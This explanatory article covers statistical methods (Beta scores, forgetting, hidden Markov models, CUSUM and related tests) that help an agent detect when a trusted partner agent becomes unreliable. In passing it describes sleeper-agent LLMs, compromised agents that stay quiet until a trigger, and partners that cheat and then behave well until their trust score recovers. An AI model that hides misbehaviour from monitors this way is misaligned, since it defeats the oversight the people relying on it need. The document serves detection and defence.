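# Detecting a Sudden Change in a Trusted Agent's Reliability Before It Does Harm

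## What it means for a trusted partner to change

A software agent is a program that acts on behalf of a person or an organisation. Agents trade in online markets, relay data across networks and help to balance power grids. In the newest kind, a large language model chooses the actions and uses other software as tools. Agents seldom work alone. When one buys from another, hands it a task or acts on its reports, the first agent (the observer) can lose something if the second (the partner) proves unreliable. Observers mostly choose partners on past performance, which works well until a partner with a good record becomes unreliable because an outsider has taken control of it, something inside it has broken, or it has decided to cheat. The observer then has to detect the change from whatever evidence it can get, ideally before the damage begins or while it is still small.

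Formal work on trust between agents goes back at least to Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), which set out a notation for trust simple enough to build into a program.

### Trust, trustworthiness and the Beta score

Everyday speech uses "trust" both for what the observer believes and for what the partner deserves. These can differ, and detection is about the gap between them. In *Coping with Inaccurate Reputation Sources*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2005) adapt a definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta and treat trust as the observer's subjective probability that the partner will perform a particular action. The observer forms this estimate before it can monitor the action, and the action affects what the observer does. The paper also posits an intrinsic probability that the partner meets its obligations in an interaction. This is the partner's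 trustworthiness, and it does not depend on what anyone believes. A partner with a trustworthiness of 0.5 breaks half its contracts on average.

The observer never sees that number. It sees outcomes, one at a time, and in the simplest models it marks each as a success or a failure. From these it computes a trust score, its running estimate of the partner's trustworthiness. A common choice is the Beta score, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed for rating traders in electronic commerce:

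Beta score = (successes + 1) / (interactions + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 come from the observer's starting assumption that every trustworthiness between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given evidence, then turns a record of *s* successes and *f* failures into a beta distribution, a bell-like curve over the possible values, with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1. The score is the mean of that curve, which in effect counts one success and one failure before the first interaction.

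| Record | Calculation | Beta score |
|---|---|---|
| No interactions yet | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| 7 successes, 1 failure | 8 / 10 | 0.80 |
| 90 successes, 10 failures | 91 / 102 | 0.89 |

The score alone doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. One success in two interactions gives a score of 0.5, and so do 100 successes in 200. Teacy and colleagues therefore attach a confidence to the score, defined as the probability that the true trustworthiness lies within a chosen distance of it. If that distance is 0.1, the confidence is about 0.3 for the short record and above 0.99 for the long one.

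So a long record is worth having, provided the partner that produced it is still the partner the observer is dealing with. The Beta score takes this for granted. As ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, point out, the underlying model gives each partner a single probability of success that holds for all time. They illustrate the trouble with a partner that has two internal states. In the good state it mostly succeeds, and at each step it has a 1% chance of slipping into a bad state, where it fails 95% of the time. Its record shows long stretches of success broken by shorter stretches of failure, and an average over the whole describes neither. (Many trust models try to cope by adding a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks old evidence at each new interaction.)

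Suppose a partner succeeds in 90% of its interactions until some moment, the change point, after which it succeeds in only 70%. An observer that knew the new rate could check the work, demand a lower price or go elsewhere. The harm comes from still relying on the 90% figure, because failures are now three times as frequent as the observer expects.

A good record also changes how the observer behaves. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, had language-model agents play a survival game in which checking a teammate's work costs a coin and relying on a wrong answer can be fatal. When one teammate proved consistently reliable, four of the six models tested cut their checking by roughly 60–85%, compared with copies of themselves that remembered nothing from earlier games, though each model had only five runs in that condition. Checking less is sensible, because checking a reliable partner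 mostly wastes money. But it means the observer looks least closely at the partner with the best record, which is a problem if that partner then changes.

### Three causes, three kinds of trace

The fall in reliability from 0.9 to 0.7 shows that the partner fails more often, but not why. The cause matters because it determines where the evidence appears.

The first kind of change is a fault, in which hardware or software breaks. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) describes how a fault leads to an error and then to a failure. A fault, such as a programming mistake or a worn component, can lie dormant for a long time. When some input or condition activates it, it produces an error, which is a wrong state inside the system. The error becomes a failure only if it affects the service users receive. This process can be gradual.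 In software ageing, for example, memory leaks and rounding errors accumulate until the program slows down or stops.

A fault such as a memory leak is unrelated to the value of the task, so a faulty partner usually fails on low-value and high-value tasks alike. But Avižienis and colleagues also describe faults that appear only when the load on the system passes a certain level. If the valuable tasks are also the ones that load the system most, failures will cluster among them, and an honest but overloaded partner will look as if it is cheating.

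In a compromise, an outsider takes control of the partner. The same taxonomy lists the aims of malicious attacks as halting the service, reading confidential information and improperly modifying the system. Of these, only a halted service is sure to show up promptly in the partner's outcomes. An intruder who copies data can let the partner complete every task correctly, and one who has planted a logic bomb (malicious code that waits for a trigger) has good reason to keep the partner working normally until the trigger comes. The trust score may even rise as successes accumulate. The traces appear elsewhere, such as in altered software, unfamiliar network connections or odd messages to third parties. Defenders therefore use attestation, a signed report from a device or program about the software it is running. For the same reason, *DynaTrust* (2026), a defence against "sleeper agents" in teams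 of language-model agents, screens the instructions that the agents send one another.

Opportunism is the partner's own decision to cheat. Teacy and colleagues distinguish a partner's capability to do as agreed from its willingness, and note that a self-interested agent may defect when it would gain more by doing so. Jøsang and Ismail recount an early case on the auction site eBay, in which three men tried to sell a fake painting for $135,805. Two of them had good feedback ratings, built up partly by rating each other favourably and partly through honest sales. The buyer grew suspicious, and the sale fell through just before the purchase. Although this is a single anecdote, it shows how sellers can build up a reputation and then exploit it in one large transaction.

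An opportunist therefore fails when it has an incentive to, mostly when the stakes are high or the relationship is about to end, and when the observer is unlikely to check. Its failures can also depend on who the observer is. Teacy and colleagues point out that a partner may put more effort into the customers it values most, so two observers can hold quite different but equally accurate records of the same partner.

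Partners with the same success rate can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose one task in four is valuable and worth ten times an ordinary one. A faulty partner that fails 30% of both kinds of task has a success rate of 0.7. So does an opportunist that completes 90% of the ordinary tasks but only 10% of the valuable ones. If the observer loses the full value of each failed task, the opportunist does more than twice as much damage per interaction. An observer that kept separate records for the two kinds of task would quickly see the difference, but a single Beta score would not distinguish the two partners.

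Real cases will not always fit neatly into these categories. An intruder who wants money may make a compromised partner behave exactly as an opportunist would. Some drops in trustworthiness are nobody's fault. *Improving trust and reputation assessment with dynamic behaviour* (Player and Griffiths, 2020) lists seasonal changes and network traffic, alongside cheaters and supply chain faults, among the reasons an agent's past may no longer predict its future. A congested network lowers the chance that the next interaction turns out as agreed, so the partner's trustworthiness, as defined above, has fallen. The observer is right to react, but would be wrong to conclude that the partner has turned against it.

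### Two meanings of "before"

Catching a change "before the partner exploits it" can mean two things, and methods that achieve one may be useless for the other.

On the strict reading, the alarm comes before the first harmful act. If a compromised partner performs every task as well as it ever did until the day it strikes, its record up to that day is exactly as probable as a sound partner's, and no calculation on the record can tell the two apart. The observer needs other evidence, from inspecting the partner or deliberately testing it. Engineers routinely do this for faults. Avižienis and colleagues describe systems that check their memory and spare components at power-up or during operation to find latent errors (errors that are present but not yet detected) before they cause failures.

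The looser reading allows some harm, as long as the alarm comes after a few small losses and before a large one. The observer can then detect the change from outcomes, provided that the small losses come first and that it recognises them as losses. The partner that drops from 0.9 to 0.7 on routine work meets both conditions if its mistakes are obvious, because the observer sees minor failures and can withdraw before it hands over anything important. The eBay sellers failed the first condition, since their honest sales gave nobody a small loss to learn from. The buyer who escaped did so before any harm, as the strict reading requires, but the suspicion can hardly have come from the ratings, which were good. An intruder who quietly copies data fails the second condition, because the observer counts each of those interactions as a success.

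Whether a loss is small or large depends on how much the observer benefits from the relationship. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when the harm is about as large as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude larger. An observer can learn from minor failures, but it may not survive a catastrophic one, or later savings may never make up for the harm.

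Exposure is the most the observer can lose to the partner before it can react. Suppose an observer gives its partner tasks worth $10 each and needs 15 interactions to notice a change and pull out. Its exposure is $150. If one of those 15 tasks is worth $5,000, the exposure is over $5,000, and reacting a few interactions sooner will barely reduce it. A trust score contains none of this information. In *Analysing the Relationship Between Risk and Trust*, Jøsang and Lo Presti (2004) remarked that few trust models in the literature at the time explicitly took risk into account. The omission is serious for anyone who wants to catch a change in time, because what counts as "in time" depends on how much the observer can afford to lose.

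### Why faster alarms are more often false

The detection delay is the number of interactions between the change point and the alarm. A false alarm is an alarm about a partner that has not changed. It can lead the observer to spend resources on a needless investigation or drop a partner that was serving it well. Statisticians measure how often false alarms occur by the mean time to false alarm, which is the average number of interactions before an unchanged partner triggers one, so a longer time is better.

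Detecting a change quickly conflicts with avoiding false alarms because even a trustworthy partner sometimes fails. Over ten interactions, a partner whose trustworthiness is still 0.9 will fail three times or more about 7% of the time, while one that has already dropped to 0.7 will fail once or not at all about 15% of the time. Ten outcomes are therefore too few to tell them apart reliably. An observer that wants to be surer has to wait for more outcomes, and if the partner has changed, each further interaction risks another loss. If the observer instead raised the alarm at the first failure, it would catch the changed partner after three or four interactions on average, but it would also accuse the unchanged one after about ten. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, calls such haste "trigger-happy".

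*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a stream of noisy measurements whose average shifts at the 500th observation, by an amount too small to see in a plot of the data. A test that adds up the evidence for a change, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, detects the shift 60 observations later. Halving the threshold would shorten that delay considerably, but the test would then raise a false alarm at observation 112. The survey adds that 60 observations take one second if the measurements arrive 60 times a second, and two months if they arrive daily. Similarly, a delay of 20 interactions with a partner may be trivial or ruinous, depending on how much the observer stakes on each.

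No threshold removes the conflict between avoiding false alarms and detecting a change quickly. A partner with a reliability of 0.9 can, by bad luck, produce any finite run of failures, so any test on outcomes that can raise an alarm can raise a false one. Designers therefore usually decide how often they can tolerate a false alarm, then look for the test with the shortest delay within that limit.

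## Why a running trust score notices a change late

Consider again the partner that succeeds in 90% of its interactions and then drops to 70%, and suppose the drop comes after 100 interactions, 90 of them successes. At the change point the Beta score is 91/102, or 0.892. Over the next *n* interactions the observer can expect 0.7*n* more successes, so the expected score is

(91 + 0.7*n*) / (102 + *n*)

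Let the observer become suspicious when the score falls below 0.8, halfway between the old rate and the new one. After 10 interactions the expected score is still 0.875, and after 50 it is 0.829. It reaches 0.8 only after 94. By then the partner has failed about 28 times since the change, where an unchanged partner would have failed about 9 times. At $10 a task, the delay has cost the observer nearly $190. (An actual record wanders around the expected one, so the score may cross 0.8 somewhat earlier or later.)

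The delay grows with the length of the partner's record, because the Beta score gives old outcomes as much weight as new ones. If the partner has completed *N* interactions at 0.9 before it changes, the same calculation gives a delay of *N* − 6 interactions. A partner with a record of 1,000 interactions can perform at the lower rate for almost 1,000 more before its expected score reaches 0.8. An observer is therefore slowest to react to the partner it has known longest, which is usually also the one it relies on most.

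### Forgetting old evidence

The obvious remedy is a forgetting factor, *r*. In Jøsang and Ismail's reputation system, the observer keeps running totals of successes and failures. After each interaction, it multiplies both totals by *r* and then adds 1 to the total that matches the new outcome. An outcome that is *k* interactions old therefore counts as *rᵏ*. With *r* = 1 the observer forgets nothing, and with *r* = 0 only the latest outcome counts. The method needs little memory because the observer stores two numbers instead of the whole history.

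ElSalamouny and colleagues show the effect with a short record and a very strong forgetting factor, *r* = 0.5. After five successes and no failures, the ordinary Beta score is 6/7, or 0.86. With forgetting, the five successes count as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, a little under 2, and the score is only 0.75. If the partner then fails once, the ordinary score drops to 0.75 and the score with forgetting drops to just under 0.5. After five successes and one failure, the observer using forgetting thinks the next interaction is about as likely to fail as to succeed. That estimate is reasonable only if partners of this kind do change so abruptly.

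For the running example, it is easiest to leave out the extra 1 and 2 in the Beta score and follow the weighted average of the outcomes alone. Suppose the partner has behaved well for long enough that this average has settled around 0.9. After *n* interactions at the new rate, the old behaviour still carries a share *r*ⁿ of the total weight, so the expected average is

0.7 + 0.2 × *r*ⁿ

This reaches 0.8 when *r*ⁿ = 0.5. The delay is now the half-life of the evidence and no longer depends on whether the partner behaved well for 1,000 interactions or 10,000, which is an improvement on the plain Beta score.

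However, the fewer outcomes the average effectively rests on, the more it fluctuates even when the partner's reliability hasn't changed. If the partner's success rate stays at 0.9, the standard deviation of the average (the usual measure of spread) is the square root of 0.09 × (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*).

| Forgetting factor | Interactions until the expected average reaches 0.8 | Standard deviation for an unchanged partner | Distance from 0.9 down to 0.8, in standard deviations |
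|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.021 | 4.7 |
| 0.98 | 35 | 0.030 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.048 | 2.1 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.069 | 1.5 |

With *r* = 0.98, six failures in a row would take the average from 0.9 to below 0.8, and an honest partner rarely fails that many times in a row. With *r* = 0.9, two failures are enough if the second comes within six interactions of the first. When a partner fails a tenth of the time at random, nearly half of its failures are followed by another within six interactions. An observer that used *r* = 0.9 and a limit of 0.8 would detect the real change after about seven interactions, but it would have raised many false alarms before then.

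Putting the extra 1 and 2 back makes the problem slightly worse, because they pull the score towards 0.5 and forgetting keeps the evidence too small to overcome them. A formula in the paper by ElSalamouny and colleagues gives the long-run expected score of a partner with success rate *θ* as (*θ* + 1 − *r*)/(3 − 2*r*). With *r* = 0.9, the unchanged partner's expected score is 0.83, so an alarm limit of 0.8 would be just below the normal score of a reliable partner.

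A sliding window, which keeps only a fixed number of the most recent outcomes, behaves similarly. With a window of 100, the expected average falls to 0.8 after 50 interactions, when half the window comes from after the change. The average has a standard deviation of 0.03 for the unchanged partner, about the same as with *r* = 0.98, but the expected score with *r* = 0.98 falls to 0.8 after 35 interactions. After 100 interactions, however, the window contains no outcomes from before the change, while *r* = 0.98 still gives them 13% of the weight.

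### The limit on certainty

Forgetting also puts a ceiling on how sure the observer can ever be. The weights 1, *r*, *r*² and so on add up to at most 1/(1 − *r*), however long the relationship lasts. With *r* = 0.98 the observer never has more than 50 interactions' worth of evidence, with *r* = 0.9 never more than 10, and with *r* = 0.5 never more than 2. (ElSalamouny and colleagues put the figure for *r* = 0.9 at eight in their text, but their own formula gives ten.)

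With only ten interactions' worth of evidence, equivalent to nine successes and one failure, the confidence measure of Teacy and colleagues (again with a distance of 0.1) is about 0.67. After 100 interactions without forgetting, it is above 0.99. An observer that forgets at this rate could deal with an excellent partner for years and still be unable to tell it confidently from a fairly good one.

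The choice of *r* therefore matters a great deal, but there is little guidance on how to set it. Jøsang and Ismail suggest matching it to how quickly the observer expects the partner to change. ElSalamouny and colleagues quote a more definite rule from Buchegger and Le Boudec's work on reputation in peer-to-peer networks. The rule sets *r* = 1 − 1/*m*, where *m* is roughly the number of interactions over which the partner's behaviour can be treated as constant. For a partner that stays the same for about 50 interactions, this gives *r* = 0.98. But the rule doesn't include a method for estimating *m*, and knowing how long the partner will stay the same would already solve much of the problem.

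### How stable the partner must be

To find out when the benefits of forgetting outweigh its drawbacks, ElSalamouny and colleagues used a hidden Markov model to represent a partner whose behaviour changes. The partner is always in one of a fixed number of states, each with its own probability of success. After every interaction it either stays in its state or moves to another, with set probabilities that depend only on its current state. The states are called "hidden" because the observer sees only the outcomes.

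The partner's current state fixes the true probability that the next interaction succeeds. The error of the trust score is then the average squared difference between the score and that true probability, taken over a long run. ElSalamouny and colleagues derived an exact formula for this error from the success rates of the states, the probabilities of moving between them, and *r*. The full formula is long, but for a partner that never leaves its state it can be rearranged into two terms:

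Error = [(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*θ*) / (3 − 2*r*)]² + *θ*(1 − *θ*)(1 − *r*) / [(1 + *r*)(3 − 2*r*)²]

The first term comes from the pull towards 0.5 and the second from random fluctuation. Both approach zero as *r* approaches 1, so for a partner that never changes, forgetting only adds error. With *θ* = 0.9, the typical error (the square root of the formula) is 0.033 at *r* = 0.98 and 0.088 at *r* = 0.9. If the partner changes state, the score also lags behind the change. A smaller *r* reduces the error from this lag but increases the other two terms.

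To see how these effects balance, ElSalamouny and colleagues plotted the error for a partner with four states, whose success probabilities are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. The partner stays in its current state with a probability they call its stability, and otherwise moves to one of the other three at random.

With a stability below 0.5, forgetting made the score worse. Such a partner stays in a state for fewer than two interactions on average, so its latest outcomes predict the next one poorly, and the observer does best by averaging over the whole record. With a stability between 0.5 and about 0.9, an intermediate value of *r* worked best. Above 0.9, the error became very sensitive to *r*. As stability and *r* both approach 1, the error has no single limit, because it depends on which of them approaches 1 faster. The error thus depends on how the length of the observer's memory compares with the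 time the partner spends in one state. They conclude that forgetting makes sense only when the partner rarely changes, and that even then the choice of *r* is critical.

The two-state partner from the same paper shows how a change can be too brief for the score. In a preprint by ElSalamouny and colleagues, the diagram of this partner gives it a 25% chance of leaving the bad state at each step, so a bad spell lasts four interactions on average. With *r* = 0.9 the weighted average needs about seven interactions to get halfway from the old rate to the new. Usually the partner has recovered before the score has registered that anything was wrong, and the observer ends up distrusting it just as it becomes reliable again. (Some partners do this on purpose, cheating for a while and then behaving well until the score recovers.)

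The partner in the running example changes once every 100 or more interactions, so its stability is about 0.99. Forgetting can help with such a partner, but a badly chosen *r* also does the most damage in this stability range.

How stable a partner seems also depends on how much of its business the observer sees. *Probabilistic trust models in network security* (ElSalamouny, 2011) models a partner that deals with others between its meetings with the observer. If the partner has a 1% chance of going bad at each interaction and the observer accounts for a fifth of its interactions, the paper's formula gives a nearly 5% chance that the partner goes bad between one meeting and the next. An occasional customer should therefore discount past outcomes faster than a regular one, though it also has fewer outcomes to learn from.

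### Tracking the hidden state

If partners do switch between states, the observer could try to work out which state the partner is in instead of averaging over all of them. *HMM-based Trust Model*, by ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen, proposes a trust score that does this with a hidden Markov model (HMM). The observer assigns a probability to each state the partner could be in and updates these probabilities in two steps after every interaction. First, it applies Bayes' theorem, multiplying each state's probability by the chance that the state would produce the observed outcome, then scaling the results so that they add up to 1. Next, it adjusts the probabilities for the chance that the partner changes state before the next interaction. The trust score is the average of the states' success rates, weighted by these probabilities.

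In the paper's example, the partner succeeds 95% of the time in a good state and 5% of the time in a bad state. The chance of moving from good to bad is 10%, and the chance of moving from bad to good is 12%. Suppose the observer is 90% sure, after a run of successes, that the partner is in the good state, and then the partner fails.

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the interaction | 0.90 | 0.10 |
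| Chance of a failure in this state | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Belief × chance | 0.045 | 0.095 |
| Belief after the failure (divide by 0.14) | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Belief about the next interaction | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The 0.63 in the last row is 0.68 × 0.88 (the partner was bad and stays bad) plus 0.32 × 0.10 (it was good and turns bad). The failure lowers the trust score from 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86 to 0.37 × 0.95 + 0.63 × 0.05 = 0.38, which is less than half. A long record of successes would not have made the drop smaller, because this observer never becomes much more than 90% sure that the partner will be good in the next interaction.

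The reaction is sharp because the two states are very different. In the running example they are much closer, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.7. The observer starts with the same 90% belief in the good state, and the partner turns bad with probability 0.01 and never recovers. One failure then raises the probability of the bad state from 10% to about 26% and lowers the trust score from 0.88 to 0.85. The observer has used all the evidence, but one failure is weak evidence when a good partner also fails one time in ten.

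A hidden Markov model can also represent two of the causes of change directly. ElSalamouny gives the example of a partner that is either secure or compromised and either reliable or overloaded, which makes four states. At each interaction, a secure partner has a 10% chance of becoming compromised and a compromised one has a 50% chance of recovering. The corresponding chances for overload are 20% and 70%. He assumes a compromised or overloaded partner responds successfully less often. This assumption is reasonable for an attack that disrupts the service, but the model would miss an intruder who doesn't affect the partner's work.

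### Where the states come from

In these examples, the success rates and the probabilities of moving between states were given. A real observer has to learn them. ElSalamouny, Sassone and Nielsen use the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard procedure that starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the values to make the recorded outcomes more probable under the model. It needs a long record, and it can get stuck on values that no small adjustment improves, even when quite different values would fit better.

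ElSalamouny and colleagues compared the hidden Markov score with the forgetting score, using the same four-state partner as before and records of 300 outcomes. The fitted model simplified the partner to two states. The hidden Markov score was more accurate when the partner changed state often. When the partner was stable, the hidden Markov score still beat forgetting for most values of *r*, but forgetting was slightly better with *r* in the right range. ElSalamouny and colleagues knew of no formal way to find that range from the outcomes alone, so an observer could not easily use this advantage.

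Which score is more accurate depends partly on the length of the record. In a simulation by ElSalamouny, two observers pooled their evidence about a partner with a stability of 0.9. The Beta score was more accurate when there were few interactions, and the hidden Markov score was more accurate when there were many. He recommends starting with the Beta score and moving to the hidden Markov score as records grow. He adds that records may never become long enough for this in a network whose members can leave and return under new names.

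A more basic difficulty is that the partner in the running example has never been in the bad state before. Its first 100 outcomes all come from the good state, so no training procedure can learn from them what its failures will look like after a change. ElSalamouny and colleagues acknowledge that when a partner never changes state, its record describes only that state, and a model trained on the record cannot represent the rest of the partner's behaviour. An observer that wants to be ready for a first compromise or betrayal has to add the bad state to the model by hand, based on experience with other partners or on a decision about how large a drop in reliability it needs to catch.

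### Estimating a level and detecting a change

Both forgetting and hidden Markov models make the running score a better estimate of the partner's current success rate. The studies above judge them by the average error of that estimate over a long run. An observer worried about a sudden change needs to detect it quickly, and a method with a low average error can still be slow to do so.

Suppose a partner's reliability switches between 0.9 and 0.7 once every 1,000 interactions. One estimator gives exactly the right rate except during the first 50 interactions after each switch, when it still gives the old one. Its squared error is 0.04 in 5% of interactions and zero otherwise, an average of 0.002. The weighted average with *r* = 0.9 responds to the switch far sooner, but random fluctuation alone gives it an average squared error of at least 0.0047. The first estimator therefore has the lower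 average error, even though an observer using it would trust the partner too much for 50 interactions after every drop. Changes are too rare to affect the average much, but they can still cause the largest losses the observer ever suffers.

The plain Beta score also discards the order of the outcomes, which is what reveals a change. A score of 0.80 after 194 interactions could come from a partner that has always succeeded about 80% of the time, or equally from one that succeeded 90% of the time for the first 100 interactions and 70% of the time after that. The score estimates the overall success rate correctly in both cases, but it doesn't show that the second partner has become less reliable.

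In the first 20 interactions after the drop, the changed partner fails six times on average. An unchanged partner would fail six or more out of 20 only about 1% of the time, so six failures are fairly strong evidence of a change. Yet these 20 outcomes lower the Beta score only from 0.89 to 0.86, because the score still includes the 100 earlier outcomes. To detect the change, the observer should measure how much better the recent outcomes fit the lower success rate than the old one. The hidden Markov model comes close to this, since the observer could track the probability of the bad state and ignore the score.

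The observer does not know which 20 interactions to look at. If it examined the latest 20 after every interaction, an unchanged partner would eventually produce six failures among them by chance. A test for a change therefore has to allow for every point where the change could have begun.

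## Testing a partner's record for a change

CUSUM (cumulative sum) allows for every possible starting point, yet the observer has to store only one number. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to the statistician E. S. Page, who proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control. Inspectors at the time used Walter Shewhart's charts to judge each measurement on its own. If a partner can only succeed or fail, such a chart must either raise an alarm at the first failure or never raise one. Page's method adds up weak evidence from many outcomes.

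### Adding up the evidence

The observer first names two success rates: the one the partner has had so far (0.9) and the lower one it wants to catch (0.7). It then compares how probable each outcome is under the two rates. A failure has a probability of 0.3 at the lower rate and 0.1 at the old one, so it is three times as probable if the partner has changed. A success is only 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 times as probable. For a run of independent outcomes these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

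- a failure adds ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10
- a success adds ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25

The total over a run of outcomes measures how strongly that run favours a change. Since the observer doesn't know when the change began, it wants the starting point that gives the largest total, but it need not try them all. Once the total drops below zero, the outcomes so far count against a change, and any later starting point does better without them. The observer therefore sets the total back to zero and carries on:

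new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + evidence from the latest outcome)

It raises the alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, *h*. The table follows ten interactions with *h* = 3.

| Interaction | Outcome | Evidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | success | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | failure | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | success | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| 5 | success | −0.25 | 0.60 |
| 6 | failure | +1.10 | 1.69 |
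| 7 | success | −0.25 | 1.44 |
| 8 | failure | +1.10 | 2.54 |
| 9 | success | −0.25 | 2.29 |
| 10 | failure | +1.10 | 3.39 (alarm) |

Four of the last eight outcomes were failures, which is about 30 times as probable at a success rate of 0.7 as at 0.9. The sum also helps estimate when the trouble began, because it was last at zero after interaction 2. Three failures in a row would raise the alarm faster, since they would take the sum from zero to 3.30.

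Resetting the sum to zero matters more than it may seem. While the partner is sound, each interaction lowers the total by 0.116 on average. Without the reset, 1,000 good interactions would bring it down to about −116. After the drop to 0.7 the total rises by only 0.154 per interaction, so it would need some 750 interactions just to get back to zero. This is the same fault that makes the Beta score slow with long-standing partners. With the reset, the sum never has to climb further than *h*, however long the partner has behaved well. At 0.154 per interaction it takes roughly 20 interactions to reach 3, where the expected Beta score took 94 to fall to 0.8. (Part of that speed comes from a low threshold, which also produces more false alarms.)

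Hospitals use the same calculation. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023), which documents a software package for this purpose, describes a CUSUM that tracks whether each patient had a bad outcome within a fixed number of days. The package also offers a risk-adjusted version, which accounts for each patient's expected risk so that a surgeon doesn't set off an alarm just by taking difficult cases.

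An observer could treat hard tasks the same way. The drop in success rate from 0.9 to 0.7 multiplies the odds of failure by 3.86. If a sound partner fails 30% of the time on a hard task, the same multiplier raises that rate to 62%. A failure on the hard task then adds only 0.73 to the sum, and a success subtracts 0.62. This would protect an honest partner whose work has simply become harder, if the observer can judge the difficulty in advance.

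CUSUM suits an observer that knows the partner's old success rate well and can specify how large a drop it needs to detect. The package's documentation warns that reducing a result to success or failure can delay detection. If the observer can see how late or how poor the work was, it should use a test that uses that information.

### The Page-Hinkley test

Researchers who monitor data streams often use the Page-Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), the two tests have the same origin and differ mainly in how they set the normal level. A standard CUSUM uses a fixed value, while the Page-Hinkley test uses the average of the record so far.

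Parhizkar, Nikravan and colleagues (2022), in *Using Change Detection to Adapt to Dynamically Changing Trustees*, combined the test with the Beta score. Their version looks only for drops. It counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and after each interaction it adds the following amount to a running total:

outcome − average of all outcomes so far + *δ*

The tolerance *δ* is the drop in success rate the observer is willing to overlook. While the partner is steady, the total rises by *δ* per interaction on average. If the partner's success rate falls by more than *δ*, the total starts to fall. The test measures how far the total has dropped below its highest value and raises an alarm when that gap exceeds a threshold, *λ*.

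With an average of 0.9 and *δ* = 0.05, each failure widens the gap by 0.85 and each success narrows it by 0.15. The gap can't go below zero, so this is a CUSUM with slightly different weights. It takes nearly six successes to cancel one failure, compared with between four and five in the CUSUM above.

Taking the normal level from the record means the observer doesn't have to state the old success rate, but the average falls along with the partner's performance. Suppose the partner drops from 0.9 to 0.7 after 100 interactions and the observer uses *λ* = 12, the value that Parhizkar and colleagues chose. Starting from zero, the expected gap would reach 12 after 80 more interactions if the average stayed at 0.9, but it takes about 200 because the average sinks towards 0.7. With fewer than about 95 interactions before the change, the expected gap never reaches 12, because the average gets too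 close to the new rate first. With 1,000 interactions before the change, the average barely moves and the delay is about 85. Unlike the Beta score, this test detects the drop faster when the partner's good record is longer.

The test therefore suits an observer who has a long record but no clear idea of the underlying probabilities. It works unchanged on graded results such as delivery times or quality marks.

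Both tests treat outcomes as independent, but a congested network or a bad batch of data can cause several failures in a row. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a paper on radio interference, applied the Page-Hinkley test to measurements that were similar to the ones just before and after them. The test raised about ten times too many alarms when it was applied to every measurement, and averaging the measurements in blocks of 100 solved the problem. An observer with one partner can rarely wait for 100 outcomes, so it might count a burst of failures with an obvious common cause as a single failure.

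### Tracking the probability of a change

Unlike these two tests, a rule by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev gives the probability that the partner has changed, if the observer can say how often changes happen. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the rule for a partner that has the same small probability, *ρ*, of changing at every interaction and never changes back. This is the two-state hidden Markov model with no way out of the bad state.

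The observer updates the probability of a change in the same way as the hidden Markov beliefs in the previous section. With *ρ* = 0.01 and the ten outcomes from the table, this probability is 30.6% after interaction 9, and the failure in interaction 10 raises it to 58%.

CUSUM with *h* = 3 also raised its alarm at this point. Under these assumptions, the alarm is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Three more failures in a row would raise the probability that it is right to 81%, then 93%, then 97%.

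If the observer raises an alarm only when the probability of a change reaches 95%, no more than 5% of its alarms should be false. The observer can also multiply this probability by what it stands to lose, which it can't do with a CUSUM score.

This probability depends on *ρ*. If the partner changes on average once in 1,000 interactions instead of once in 100, the probability of a change given the same ten outcomes falls from 58% to 11%. A company that runs thousands of similar devices may know how often one breaks down, so Shiryaev's rule is a good choice for faults of that kind. There is usually much less evidence about how often partners are compromised. For opportunism, the assumption that a change is equally likely to start at every interaction is doubtful, because the partner decides when to cheat.

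An observer that cannot estimate *ρ* can use a limiting case, the Shiryaev–Roberts test. For each point at which a change could have started, the test calculates the ratio of the outcomes' likelihood under that change to their likelihood under no change. It then adds these ratios together, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest.

### When the rates are unknown

A CUSUM designed to detect a drop to 0.7 can miss a smaller one. With the weights used above, the sum rises on average only if the partner fails more than 18.6% of the time. If a partner slips from 0.9 to 0.85, its failure rate rises from 10% to 15%, but the sum still falls on average, so an alarm would come only by chance.

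The generalised likelihood ratio test removes the need to name the new rate. For every possible starting point, the observer finds the success rate that best fits the outcomes since then and compares it with the old rate. In the ten-interaction example, the best starting point is again interaction 3. Four of the eight outcomes from there on are failures, so the best-fitting success rate is 0.5. The evidence for a change is

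4 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 4 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 4.09

CUSUM gave a lower score, 3.39, for the same outcomes. Choosing the best-fitting success rate inflates the evidence even when nothing has changed, so this test's higher score doesn't mean that it is better at finding changes. A single failure scores ln(1/0.1) = 2.30, since a success rate of zero fits it perfectly. Two in a row score 4.61, so a threshold of 3 would flag a sound partner after any two consecutive failures. This test therefore needs a higher threshold than CUSUM.

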